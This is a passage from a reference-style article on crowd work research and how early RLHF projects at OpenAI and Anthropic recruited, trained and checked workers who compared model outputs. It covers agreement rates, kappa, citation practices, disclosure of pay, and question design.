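# Crowdsourcing research and the collection of human feedback for AI

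## Crowd work and learning from human feedback

Crowd work is paid online work, often divided into small tasks, for someone the worker is unlikely to meet. The person or organisation that posts the tasks and pays for them is called the requester. The people who do the tasks are called workers, although companies also call them crowdworkers, labelers, annotators, raters or contractors. From about 2008, researchers in several branches of computing studied how requesters could get reliable judgements from workers and how the work affected them.

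Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots. Workers compare a model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train the model towards outputs that people prefer. The method needs a great many human judgements, so developers who adopted it became requesters, often through a contractor, and ran into problems that crowd work researchers had already studied. This section covers how much RLHF took from that research and which of the faults those researchers had described came back.

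### One task on Mechanical Turk

In *Designs for a future crowd work market*, an unfinished dissertation draft, Silberman called Amazon Mechanical Turk the dominant market for small online tasks. Amazon first built the system for its own operations. Its founder Jeff Bezos then decided to sell it to other companies, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the service opened in 2005. It was named after a chess-playing "automaton" of 1769 that had a human chess master hidden inside. Kauffman, who relied on the service as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one time. Amazon shut it permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

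The unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Amazon gave the example of identifying the colour of the car in a photo. A requester with 10,000 photos would post 10,000 HITs, and hundreds of workers could work on them at once. The requester wrote a title, a description and keywords to help workers find the task, set a reward, and chose how many workers should answer for each photo. Amazon pointed out that collecting several answers to one HIT let the requester see whether workers agreed.

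Suppose a requester had 10,000 photos and paid three workers per photo five cents each to look at them. The workers would earn $1,500, and Amazon would charge the requester a further 20%, or $300, at the rates in its *Pricing*. The fee rose to 40% of the reward for HITs with ten or more workers. Nine opinions on every photo would cost $5,400 in total and ten would cost $7,000, so requesters had some reason to use no more than nine workers.

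A worker saw a list of the HITs open to her and accepted one, which started a timer. She answered "red" and submitted, and the site offered her another photo. If the time ran out, the HIT went back to the pool for someone else. She could also return it unfinished, which earned her nothing but did not affect her rating.

The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the answer. Workers were paid only for approved answers, but the system eventually approved an answer automatically if the requester did nothing. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*, a guide for requesters, advised them to reject only answers that showed no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise workers for misreading unclear instructions. Requesters did not have to follow this advice. Amazon took no part in the decision, as its *FAQs* told workers, and anyone who thought a rejection was mistaken could write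 to the requester, who might not check messages every day. Silberman notes that a requester could reject work for any reason or none, and still keep and use it.

Besides losing the worker five cents, a rejection could shut them out of later tasks. Amazon recorded the percentage of each worker's submitted HITs that requesters had approved and the total number approved, and requesters could close a task to anyone below a chosen level on either measure. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that requesters commonly required 5,000 or more approved HITs. Workers who discussed the matter on Reddit took a median of 2.25 months to reach 5,000, but this estimate rests on only a handful of threads.

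Many of the tasks had an answer that a second person could check. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of the HIT groups posted in December 2015 involved recording information from an image, often a sales receipt, and another 26% involved transcribing audio or video. Requesters also posted more open-ended work, including surveys and content moderation. Amazon advertised the service as a source of human feedback for checking and retraining machine-learning models.

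### Who studied crowd work, and why

Several research communities have studied crowd work, and they wanted different things from the same workers. Human computation grew out of artificial intelligence research in the mid-2000s. Its researchers treat human input as one component of an algorithm, so with the car photos they would ask how many people to consult and how to combine their answers. Human-computer interaction began with the design of systems such as aircraft cockpits, where a confusing display could cause deaths, and its researchers study the worker's screen and how people use it. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) split off from human-computer interaction to study software for groups and organisations. It has the closest ties to social science, and its researchers more readily raise questions of power between requester and worker. Silberman, who draws these distinctions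 between the three fields, adds that their members often share a laboratory or a department.

Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, used crowd work mostly to get labelled text for training and testing their systems. Some objected early to the wages and the lack of workers' rights, though *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* also cites evidence that the field's awareness of the ethical issues stayed limited while its use of crowd work grew every year.

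The literature was scattered as a result. For *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) searched 22 conferences and 17 journals for work from 2009 onwards, found 1,013 papers and kept 257 as relevant. None of the 22 conferences was dedicated to natural language processing. Daniel and colleagues defined the quality of a task as how far its output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations. This definition is sensible for a buyer of labels, but it leaves open whether the requester's expectations were sound.

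### *The Future of Crowd Work*

In *The Future of Crowd Work*, presented at the 2013 CSCW conference, Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues (2013) tried to bring together the concerns of buyers and workers. They asked whether one could foresee a crowd workplace "in which we would want our children to participate", and deliberately left "we" vague so that readers with different values could apply the question to themselves. They answered that crowd work might bring income to regions with stagnant economies, or might become badly paid piecework for people whom requesters regarded as interchangeable and untrustworthy.

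Their framework compares a crowd market to a distributed computing system, with workers as the processors. Both require dividing a job into parts, assigning each part, and combining the results. But workers differ from processors in motivation. Processors are usually reliable and do not get bored, whereas workers can leave at any moment, and requesters make no lasting commitment to them either.

The paper derives twelve research areas from this. Six concern the work process: workflow, task assignment, hierarchy, real-time response, synchronous collaboration and quality control. Three concern computation: crowds guiding AIs, AIs guiding crowds, and platform design. Three concern the workers: job design, reputation and motivation. The paper also proposes next steps, including a career ladder on which an untrusted beginner could become a trusted worker, then an hourly contractor and eventually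 an employee.

Kittur and colleagues sought workers' views by paying people on Mechanical Turk $2 each to comment on the twelve areas. Fifty-two workers in the United States and 52 in India replied, and the researchers dropped four incomplete or inconsistent responses, leaving 100. All the workers had more than 500 approved tasks, with averages of about 9,000 for the Americans and 6,600 for the Indians. The researchers called the survey informal. It did not include anyone who had tried the platform and given up, so it is better evidence of what experienced workers complained about than of how common the complaints were.

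Many of the complaints were about requesters. Workers described badly designed jobs, unclear instructions and too little feedback, and they wanted reputation rankings for employers like the ones applied to workers. The authors agreed from their own experience that poor work often came from poor task design. This is plausible, but neither group measured it, and workers had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Workers also criticized one another. One wrote, "People collude to agree on wrong answers to trick the system."

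The paper cites estimates that 30% or more of submissions on Mechanical Turk might be poor. It describes two main remedies: designing tasks so that bad work is difficult, and filtering the answers afterwards. Requesters can filter by including gold questions, whose answers they already know, or by giving less weight to workers who disagree with the rest. Kittur and colleagues warned that both filters may be impossible for tasks that are subjective or ask for something new, such as an essay. Judging a chatbot's answer is closer to marking an essay, which is subjective, than to naming the colour of a car.

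The workers were least excited about crowds guiding AIs, the area closest to RLHF. The paper suggested they might have good reason, since they could be training their own replacements. It also suggested that researchers model the biases and intuitions people bring to their answers instead of treating those answers as the truth.

### RLHF in three steps

Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book-length introduction to the method, Lambert explains that human comparisons of answers are used instead. He says they work well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The method usually starts with a language model that has already been trained on example answers.

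In the first step, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt and a worker judges which is better. The records of these choices are called preference data. Some projects also ask workers how much better the answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie, but developers commonly reduce the ratings to a binary signal before training, so "far better" and "barely better" count the same. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, because the worker only judges it better than the alternatives shown.

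The second step turns the choices into scores. Developers train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.6, the difference is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the reward model predicts that a worker will choose A about four times in five. Equal scores give 0.5. The prediction depends only on the difference, so it stays the same if ten is added to both scores.

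Training adjusts the reward model to make workers' actual choices as probable as possible, with larger adjustments for more surprising choices. In the example, the adjustment widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − 0.80, or 0.20, if the worker picks A, and narrows it in proportion to 0.80 if the worker picks B. A mistaken click on a fairly clear pair therefore has about four times the effect of a correct answer, although many correct answers will outweigh it. The basic formula also gives each answer a single score for everybody, so when two groups of people want different things, that score can only be a compromise between them.

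In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the language model from drifting too far from its original version. No worker needs to read these answers. Random errors in the preference data may largely cancel out, but a bias that many workers share, such as favoring long answers, gets into the reward model and then into the chatbot.

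Developers often collect new comparisons as the model changes, because comparisons are most useful when they concern outputs from the current model or a close relative. They often buy them from specialist data companies. Lambert writes that a typical contract provides weekly deliveries for six weeks and that a smaller one costs about $500,000. He calls this collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Anyone who wants to know what RLHF projects borrowed from crowd work research has to rely largely on what those projects chose to publish.

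### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same judgement, is the easiest figure to compare across projects. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two workers who decided every two-way choice by tossing coins would still agree on about half of them.

Kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement one would expect by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

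κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In a balanced two-way choice, where each worker picks each side half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Comparisons of two answers come close to this if the requester shuffles their order. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, and a rate of 63% gives 0.26. The ten-point drop in the agreement rate therefore removes more than two-fifths of the agreement beyond chance.

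The correction matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two workers sort chatbot answers into harmful and harmless, and each marks 90% of them harmless. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.44, slightly lower than it would be for 73% agreement when both labels are equally common.

A low kappa does not prove that workers were careless. Suppose every pair is as close as the one in the Bradley-Terry example, so each worker independently prefers the better answer with probability 0.80. Two workers will then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pairs. With the order shuffled, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is only 0.36 even though both workers apply the same standard.

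## What the main human feedback projects did, reported and cited

Five papers from 2019 to 2022 describe in some detail how developers collected preference data for language models. Four came from OpenAI and the fifth from Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. OpenAI had a contractor manage the workers in its first project and was unhappy with the results, so its researchers trained workers themselves in the next three. Anthropic hired people on Mechanical Turk and left more to the workers' judgement.

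### OpenAI's first attempt

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Workers saw four continuations or summaries at a time and picked the best. About 5,000 choices were enough for each style, while the summaries took up to 60,000.

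OpenAI bought these choices from Scale AI, a data-labelling company that found the workers and checked them. The researchers supplied a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 examples they had labelled themselves. Scale first taught the task to a small number of trusted workers and had them answer many questions. If several of them agreed on an answer, Scale treated it as the known answer and kept the question as a benchmark, or gold question. It then mixed the benchmarks in with the real questions it sent to freelancers, estimated each freelancer's reliability, and dropped those who did badly.

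The researchers collected choices while the model was training, so that workers would judge its latest outputs. This made quality harder to control. By the time Scale identified a worker whose answers were poor, the reward model might already have learned from them. Scale also had to change its usual checks so that it could return answers quickly.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what workers liked least. The instructions for the cheerful-fiction task told workers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model was soon producing nothing else. The workers had no way to raise an alarm, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out only after training had finished. The paper suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let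 any worker stop a training run that had gone wrong.

Two of the researchers later labelled a sample of the questions. On the Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two workers agreed 46% of the time, and a researcher and a worker agreed 38% of the time. The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and workers, but the 38% comes from an appendix table that covers every pairing and is probably right. On the cheerful fiction, the table gives 62% for two researchers, 38% for two workers and 44% for a researcher and a worker.

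The workers rewarded summaries that mostly copied sentences from the original. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the workers were judging quality differently than the researchers intended, and named data quality as the limiting factor in their experiments.

### Training the workers directly

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to the Reddit summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) quoted the earlier paper on the mismatch and responded by switching to collecting comparisons in large batches between training runs and dealing directly with the workers.

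The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few workers, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New workers were paid to train on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the workers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and paid them by the hour.

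After the training, workers could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasionally video calls with individual workers. Each worker also received some questions from a common pool, about 10–20% of the total, which let the researchers measure agreement and show workers where they had differed from others. The researchers dismissed the workers who performed worst.

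In the main text, Stiennon and colleagues report that workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error are two and four percentage points respectively, so the two rates may well be equal. The 77% covers only comparisons between summaries by a single early model, which the researchers used because they had labelled more of these than of any other kind. For the whole training set, they estimated agreement between workers and researchers at 73%, which is the better guide to the quality of the data.

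Agreement with the researchers varied widely around these averages, from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a comparison beforehand agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Discussion evidently removes much of the disagreement, but it could do this by leading people to adopt the same view as well as by correcting mistakes.

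Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used a similar approach for a model that answers questions by searching the web and quoting its sources. They hired ten people through Upwork, who provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 through the labelling company Surge AI, who provided the rest. Most of the workers had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers gave them a video, detailed written instructions and a paid trial of a few hours, and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every worker. Researchers agreed with workers 74% of the time, and workers agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement.

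Each of these comparisons took about ten minutes, a long time by the standards of Mechanical Turk, because workers had to judge whether the references supported the claims in an answer. Workers also produced some 6,200 demonstrations, in which they searched the web and answered a question themselves, spending about 15 minutes on each. The demonstrations and the 21,500 comparisons together took roughly 5,100 hours.

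Workers on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had to judge answers to almost any request that OpenAI's customers might make. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted people who would notice harmful or sensitive content, and chose about 40 from candidates on Upwork and at Scale AI. The screening test measured how often candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement and an average score of six out of seven for the written replies, but did not apply these thresholds strictly.

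Those hired received training on the project and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they kept the team small to make it easier to communicate with people doing the job full-time. These workers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group came from the same suppliers but took no screening test and produced no training data, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. This suggests that a team can reach this level of agreement without such a test. The screening may still have worked, since it selected mainly for sensitivity to harmful content, and people who notice more potential problems may well disagree more about how to weigh them.

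Anthropic's project appeared a few weeks after OpenAI's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers on Mechanical Turk held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers warned this second group that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the first task. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Workers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons.

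### What the agreement rates show

The agreement rates are not directly comparable because Ziegler's workers chose from four options, while workers in the other projects mostly chose from two or ranked options, which can be treated as a set of pairwise choices. The table therefore gives an approximate kappa in brackets, assuming chance agreement of 25% for four options and 50% for two.

| Project | Hired through | Preparation and contact | Two researchers | Researcher and worker | Two workers |
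|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Scale AI | Short instructions, labelled examples, benchmark questions | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Paid training, chat room, office hours | 73% (0.46) | 73% (0.46) | 72% (0.44) |
| Nakano and colleagues | Upwork, Surge AI | Paid trial, video, written instructions | – | 74% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
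| Ouyang and colleagues | Upwork, Scale AI | Screening test, training, chat room | – | – | 72.6% (0.45) |
| Bai and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Workers largely interpreted the criteria themselves | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

The clearest change is between the first two rows, which concern the same kind of Reddit summary. The kappa between researchers and workers rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020, when it matched the kappa among researchers. Researchers agreed with one another about equally in both projects, with a kappa of 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so the judgements were probably about equally difficult.

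This is good evidence that the second approach as a whole worked better, at least from the requester's point of view, but it doesn't show which part made the difference. OpenAI changed the recruitment, training, feedback and timing all at once. It also kept only workers who agreed with the researchers, which would have raised the rate even if the training had no effect.

Agreement with researchers is also a narrow measure of quality. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good themselves, and they hired workers because they could not make enough comparisons on their own. Daniel and colleagues had similarly defined quality in crowd work as meeting the requester's expectations. This standard is reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts. For tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researchers' labels were probably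 not the right standard, and that developers should hire people from the groups the model would affect.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the 72.6% agreement among their InstructGPT workers with the 73% among researchers in the summary project. The comparison shows that the workers were reasonably consistent on a wider and more sensitive range of requests, but not that they chose what the researchers would have chosen. The figures come from different people doing different tasks, and two workers can agree with each other while both differ from the researchers.

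Anthropic's 63% is the lowest agreement rate for a choice between two options. Recruiting on Mechanical Turk, using looser criteria, and having workers judge replies in conversations they had started themselves could each have lowered agreement. The data were still useful. Bai and colleagues found that workers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but warned against reading too much into this result.

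### What the papers cited

Reference lists give one measure of how much these projects drew on earlier research. A strict count would include any work mainly about how to recruit, instruct or check paid annotators, how to measure or combine their labels, or what conditions they work under. It would exclude datasets that crowdworkers happened to label and general papers on training models from human feedback.

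The four OpenAI papers, in order of publication, list 48, 73, 30 and 91 references, a total of 242 including repeats. None of these references clearly meets the rule. Only one has "crowdsourcing" in its title. Ouyang and colleagues cite it, but it is about how well language models handle new tasks when given instructions originally written for crowdworkers.

Three references come close. Ziegler and colleagues cited Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler on the reliability of human feedback for training translation systems, but mentioned only the paper's learning method. Stiennon and colleagues cited Chaganty, Mussman and Liang on the cost of correcting automatic measures of text quality, as one of several sources showing that such measures match human judgement poorly. They also cited ACUTE-Eval, a method for evaluating chatbots, to support their decision to collect comparisons instead of ratings.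 Only this last citation justified a choice about how to collect labels.

Some references to the study of human judgement come from more distant fields. Stiennon and colleagues cited the psychologist Rensis Likert's 1932 paper on measuring attitudes, the source of their rating scale. Nakano and colleagues cited a review of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, because they were worried about the model's users. They did not discuss whether this bias might also affect the workers.

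In the related work section of Anthropic's paper, Bai and colleagues discuss other language models trained on human data, the safety of language models and the effects of model size, but they too discuss no research on crowd work.

The four findings behind the total of none in 242 are not independent. Jeff Wu was an author of all four OpenAI papers, and Paul Christiano of three. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the first OpenAI paper and later on Anthropic's. Researchers tend to reuse the references they know, so the count largely reflects the citation habits of one connected group.

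### How the knowledge could have travelled

Researchers can also use a method without citing where it came from. Scale's benchmark questions are the clearest case. They were gold questions, which were well known by 2013, so OpenAI was buying an established method along with the labels. Scale may have learned it from the research, from other companies or from its own experience. OpenAI saw little of how the method worked because, as Ziegler and colleagues noted, Scale did not show customers the answers it collected only for quality control or the data from poor workers that it threw away.

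Ideas also reached these projects from the evaluation of language systems, including work such as ACUTE-Eval, where researchers had been asking people to rate computer-written text for years. Some of that field's concerns appear in the projects' papers without a citation. When Nakano and colleagues compared their model's answers with popular answers on Reddit, they hired new workers who had not seen the detailed instructions and removed the references from the model's answers. They justified these choices by "ecological validity", meaning how closely a test resembles real use, and "blinding", which keeps judges from knowing where an answer came from. Both ideas are standard in experiments with people.

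Ouyang and colleagues thanked several outside researchers for feedback on their approach, including Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger, who have studied how people label hate speech, and Kate Crawford, who has written about the labour behind AI. The acknowledgement does not include details of their advice.

At least six of the people whom Stiennon and colleagues thanked for their labels also appear in the acknowledgements for InstructGPT. They had already learned from the earlier project what OpenAI's researchers were looking for, and could presumably help other workers in the chat room.

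Researchers worked out much of the rest by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues first asked workers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but gave this up because good workers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed. Stiennon and colleagues put a similar comparison into most batches to check whether workers' standards were shifting, and found little change. Nakano and colleagues removed a button for flagging bad questions because they thought workers were overusing it. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking workers whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because it required too much guessing about how people would use the answer.

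One can read this history as neglect. Despite Kittur and colleagues' warning about gold questions, OpenAI began with brief instructions and benchmark questions for a subjective task, and changed its approach only after a disappointing project. The later papers also treat some old subjects as if nobody had studied them. Nakano and colleagues gave no source for the "conventional wisdom" that labelling tasks should be quick and repeatable, and suggested that future research try breaking their task into simpler parts. Ouyang and colleagues called the design of feedback interfaces an "interesting human-computer interaction problem" without mentioning the existing work on it.

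The other interpretation, which is more favourable to the projects, is that they rediscovered the earlier findings independently. In about a year, OpenAI went from the contractor's benchmark questions to paid training, regular feedback and direct contact, which is close to what the workers in Kittur's survey had asked for. The earlier research also offered no ready method for training a reward model. It had not established how many comparisons a language model needed or how errors in them would affect the model's behaviour, so the researchers had to find out by experiment.

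The projects neglected the crowdsourcing literature, at least in print, and rediscovered a good part of what it said about quality. But requesters who work by trial and error mainly learn about problems that show up in the product. Poor instructions lead to a worse model, which researchers notice. Low pay or stressful work may not visibly harm the model, so requesters who learn only from results have less reason to look into them. OpenAI did ask its workers about their experience, which shows that its researchers cared about more than the labels, but it published less about the terms of the work than about its quality.

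### What the projects disclosed

These papers are quite open in some respects. Ziegler and colleagues published their full instructions and released some of their labels. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and Nakano and colleagues released comparisons and their instructions. Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness data and promised to publish the rest. Ouyang and colleagues provided the instructions for their final evaluations and examples of the model's outputs.

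Two of the projects also described their workers. Of the 21 workers who answered a voluntary survey in the summary project, 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino. Of the 19 who answered for InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The samples are small, but they show that a few dozen people, many of them young and well educated, supplied the preferences that OpenAI trained its models on.

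The same 19 people answered questions about the job. Seventeen agreed that they had been paid fairly and two were neutral. Nakano and colleagues also found that most of their workers considered the pay fair, and they asked what shortcuts people had found. These results are encouraging, but the employers asked the questions, and people who had left early were less likely to answer. Nakano and colleagues surveyed only those who had completed at least 32 tasks.

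Readers cannot check the workers' opinion of their pay, because the OpenAI papers do not give the rates. Stiennon et al. and Nakano et al. report that they paid by the hour but not how much. When Ouyang et al. presented their work at a machine learning conference, the organisers' checklist included a question about whether they had reported workers' hourly wages. They answered "No" and were not required to add the figures.

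Reporting wages matters for the science as well as for the workers. Without a reported wage, nobody can work out what WebGPT's 5,100 hours cost, or whether better pay contributed to the better labels after 2019. Published label counts also don't show how much work people did. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that, in a short training run, finding good workers can easily take more work than producing the labels used in the experiment.

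Later developers have not filled these gaps. The early projects at least released many of their comparisons, whereas Lambert still found data collection opaque in 2026.

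## Writing instructions and designing the comparison

To interpret an agreement rate, readers need to know what question the workers answered. In a comparison task, the requester decides how to word the question, what to explain beforehand, what to show on the screen and which answers to allow. Survey researchers have long known that these details change people's answers. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, list four stages of answering a survey question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing a response. Errors can arise at each stage, in labelling as well as in surveys. The design matters even more if people often construct their preferences on the spot from cues in the context, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

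### Checkable questions before opinions

*Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) tested whether workers could stand in for experts on a matter of opinion. Workers rated the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles, and the researchers compared their ratings with experienced Wikipedia administrators' ratings of the same versions.

In the first experiment, workers used seven-point scales to rate each article's writing, accuracy, neutrality, structure and overall quality. They also had to suggest improvements, mainly so that the researchers could tell whether they had read the article. The job paid five cents. Within two days, 58 workers had supplied 210 ratings, but the correlation with the administrators' ratings was only 0.50 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Almost half the suggestions were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence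 pasted in for every article, and 64 of the ratings had taken less than a minute. The researchers flagged 59% of all ratings as suspect, and eight workers had submitted nearly three-quarters of these.

For the second experiment, the researchers changed the task. Workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and provide four to six keywords that summarised it before they rated its overall quality. This time 124 workers supplied 277 ratings.

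| | First version | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless written responses | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings completed in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Kittur and colleagues offered several reasons for the improvement. A worker who wanted to cheat now had to invent plausible counts and keywords, which took about as much effort as doing the job honestly. Workers could also tell from the questions that someone would check their answers. Finally, counting the references and thinking of keywords familiarized workers with the article enough to have an opinion on it, partly because administrators look at similar features when they judge quality.

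The evidence that careless work fell is convincing, although the two versions asked for different written responses and the longer one was bound to take more time. The evidence that the ratings improved is weaker. With only 14 articles, a rise in the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be due to chance. The second version also replaced several ratings with one, so the checkable questions may not explain all of the improvement. The pay apparently stayed at five cents, so the typical worker's earnings fell from about $2.00 an hour to about $0.73.

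The lesson applies to RLHF because a preference is also an opinion. Although a requester cannot verify that a worker really prefers answer A, they can check whether the worker noticed that it gives the wrong date.

### Unclear instructions and pilot studies

Checkable questions make workers read, but they do not help if workers understand the main question differently. Eckman and colleagues recommend that requesters follow rules from survey research by avoiding ambiguous terms and leading wording, keeping scales consistent across items, and writing at a tenth-grade reading level or lower. Definitions should be on the screen, because workers may not follow a link or hover over a word. Requesters should also avoid double-barrelled questions, which ask about two things at once. A worker asked whether a reply is "accurate and polite" has no good way to describe one that is accurate but rude.

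The usual way to find such problems is a pilot study, a small trial before the main job. A pilot also shows how long the task takes, which the requester needs to know to set a fair price. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 171 articles published between 2012 and 2021 that mentioned pilots with crowdworkers, and found that they often left out basic details such as the number of workers and what they earned. Some researchers wrote only that they had revised the task repeatedly until it was simple and effective, which doesn't tell another requester what went wrong or how to fix it. Much of the knowledge about writing tasks therefore stays with the people who have run many of them. This may be one reason RLHF researchers had to learn so much by trial and error.

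Software can catch some problems earlier. Oppenlaender and colleagues mention one tool that automatically finds ambiguities in instructions and another that estimates how clear a task is. But a tool that checks only the instructions cannot detect a difficult case that the requester did not foresee.

Workers can reveal such cases if the task lets them. In structured labelling, a person sorts doubtful items into groups and decides later which label each group should have. A crowd work system called Revolt uses a similar idea. Several workers label each item, explain their labels where they disagree, and help sort the doubtful items into groups for the requester to decide on. In the task of naming car colours, workers might split between "blue" and "green" for turquoise cars. The requester could then choose one label for all the turquoise cars, without having thought of them in advance.

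Stiennon and colleagues first tested their summary tasks on a few workers. The final instructions included a list of frequently asked questions, based on what those workers had asked, and a table translating Reddit slang into ordinary English.

### The order of questions

The order of questions can change workers' answers, even when the questions are clear. In a 2022 study by Jacob Beck and colleagues, workers labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The order had much less effect on offensive language, which workers found in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and in 35.4% when it came second.

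Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who report these figures in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether such differences carry over into models. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and randomly assigned them to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and three people in each group labelled each of 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained separate versions of BERT, an older language model often used for sorting text, on each group's labels. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on tweets with the label and tweets without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores below use test labels from all five groups.

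| Layout | Tweets labelled hate speech | Tweets labelled offensive | Model score, hate speech | Model score, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
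| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

The order effect on hate speech appeared again but was much smaller, at 1.4 percentage points when the questions alternated and 1.7 when workers finished one question for all their tweets before starting the other. Beck's seven-point gap is therefore not a reliable guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Putting both questions on one screen made a bigger difference and produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it requires the fewest clicks.

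The layout had a modest effect on the models, with a gap of two or three points between the best and worst. For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels performed worst, even when tested on other one-screen labels. This suggests that those labels were harder to learn from, not only that they reflected a different standard. There was no such pattern for hate speech.

It is unclear which layout is right. Kern and colleagues point out that if each tweet has a true label, the layout adds errors, whereas if the answers are all equally valid, the requester has changed the meaning of "hate speech" by rearranging the screen. The labels were yes-or-no, so the size of the effect on preference data and reward models is unknown. But an interface that asks whether an answer is harmful just before asking which answer is better clearly risks a similar effect.

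The order of the items can also affect workers' judgments. A mediocre answer may look better after a terrible one, or a worker may carry her opinion of one item over to the next. Eckman and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order, so that these effects do not all bias the results in the same direction.

### How much to leave to the worker
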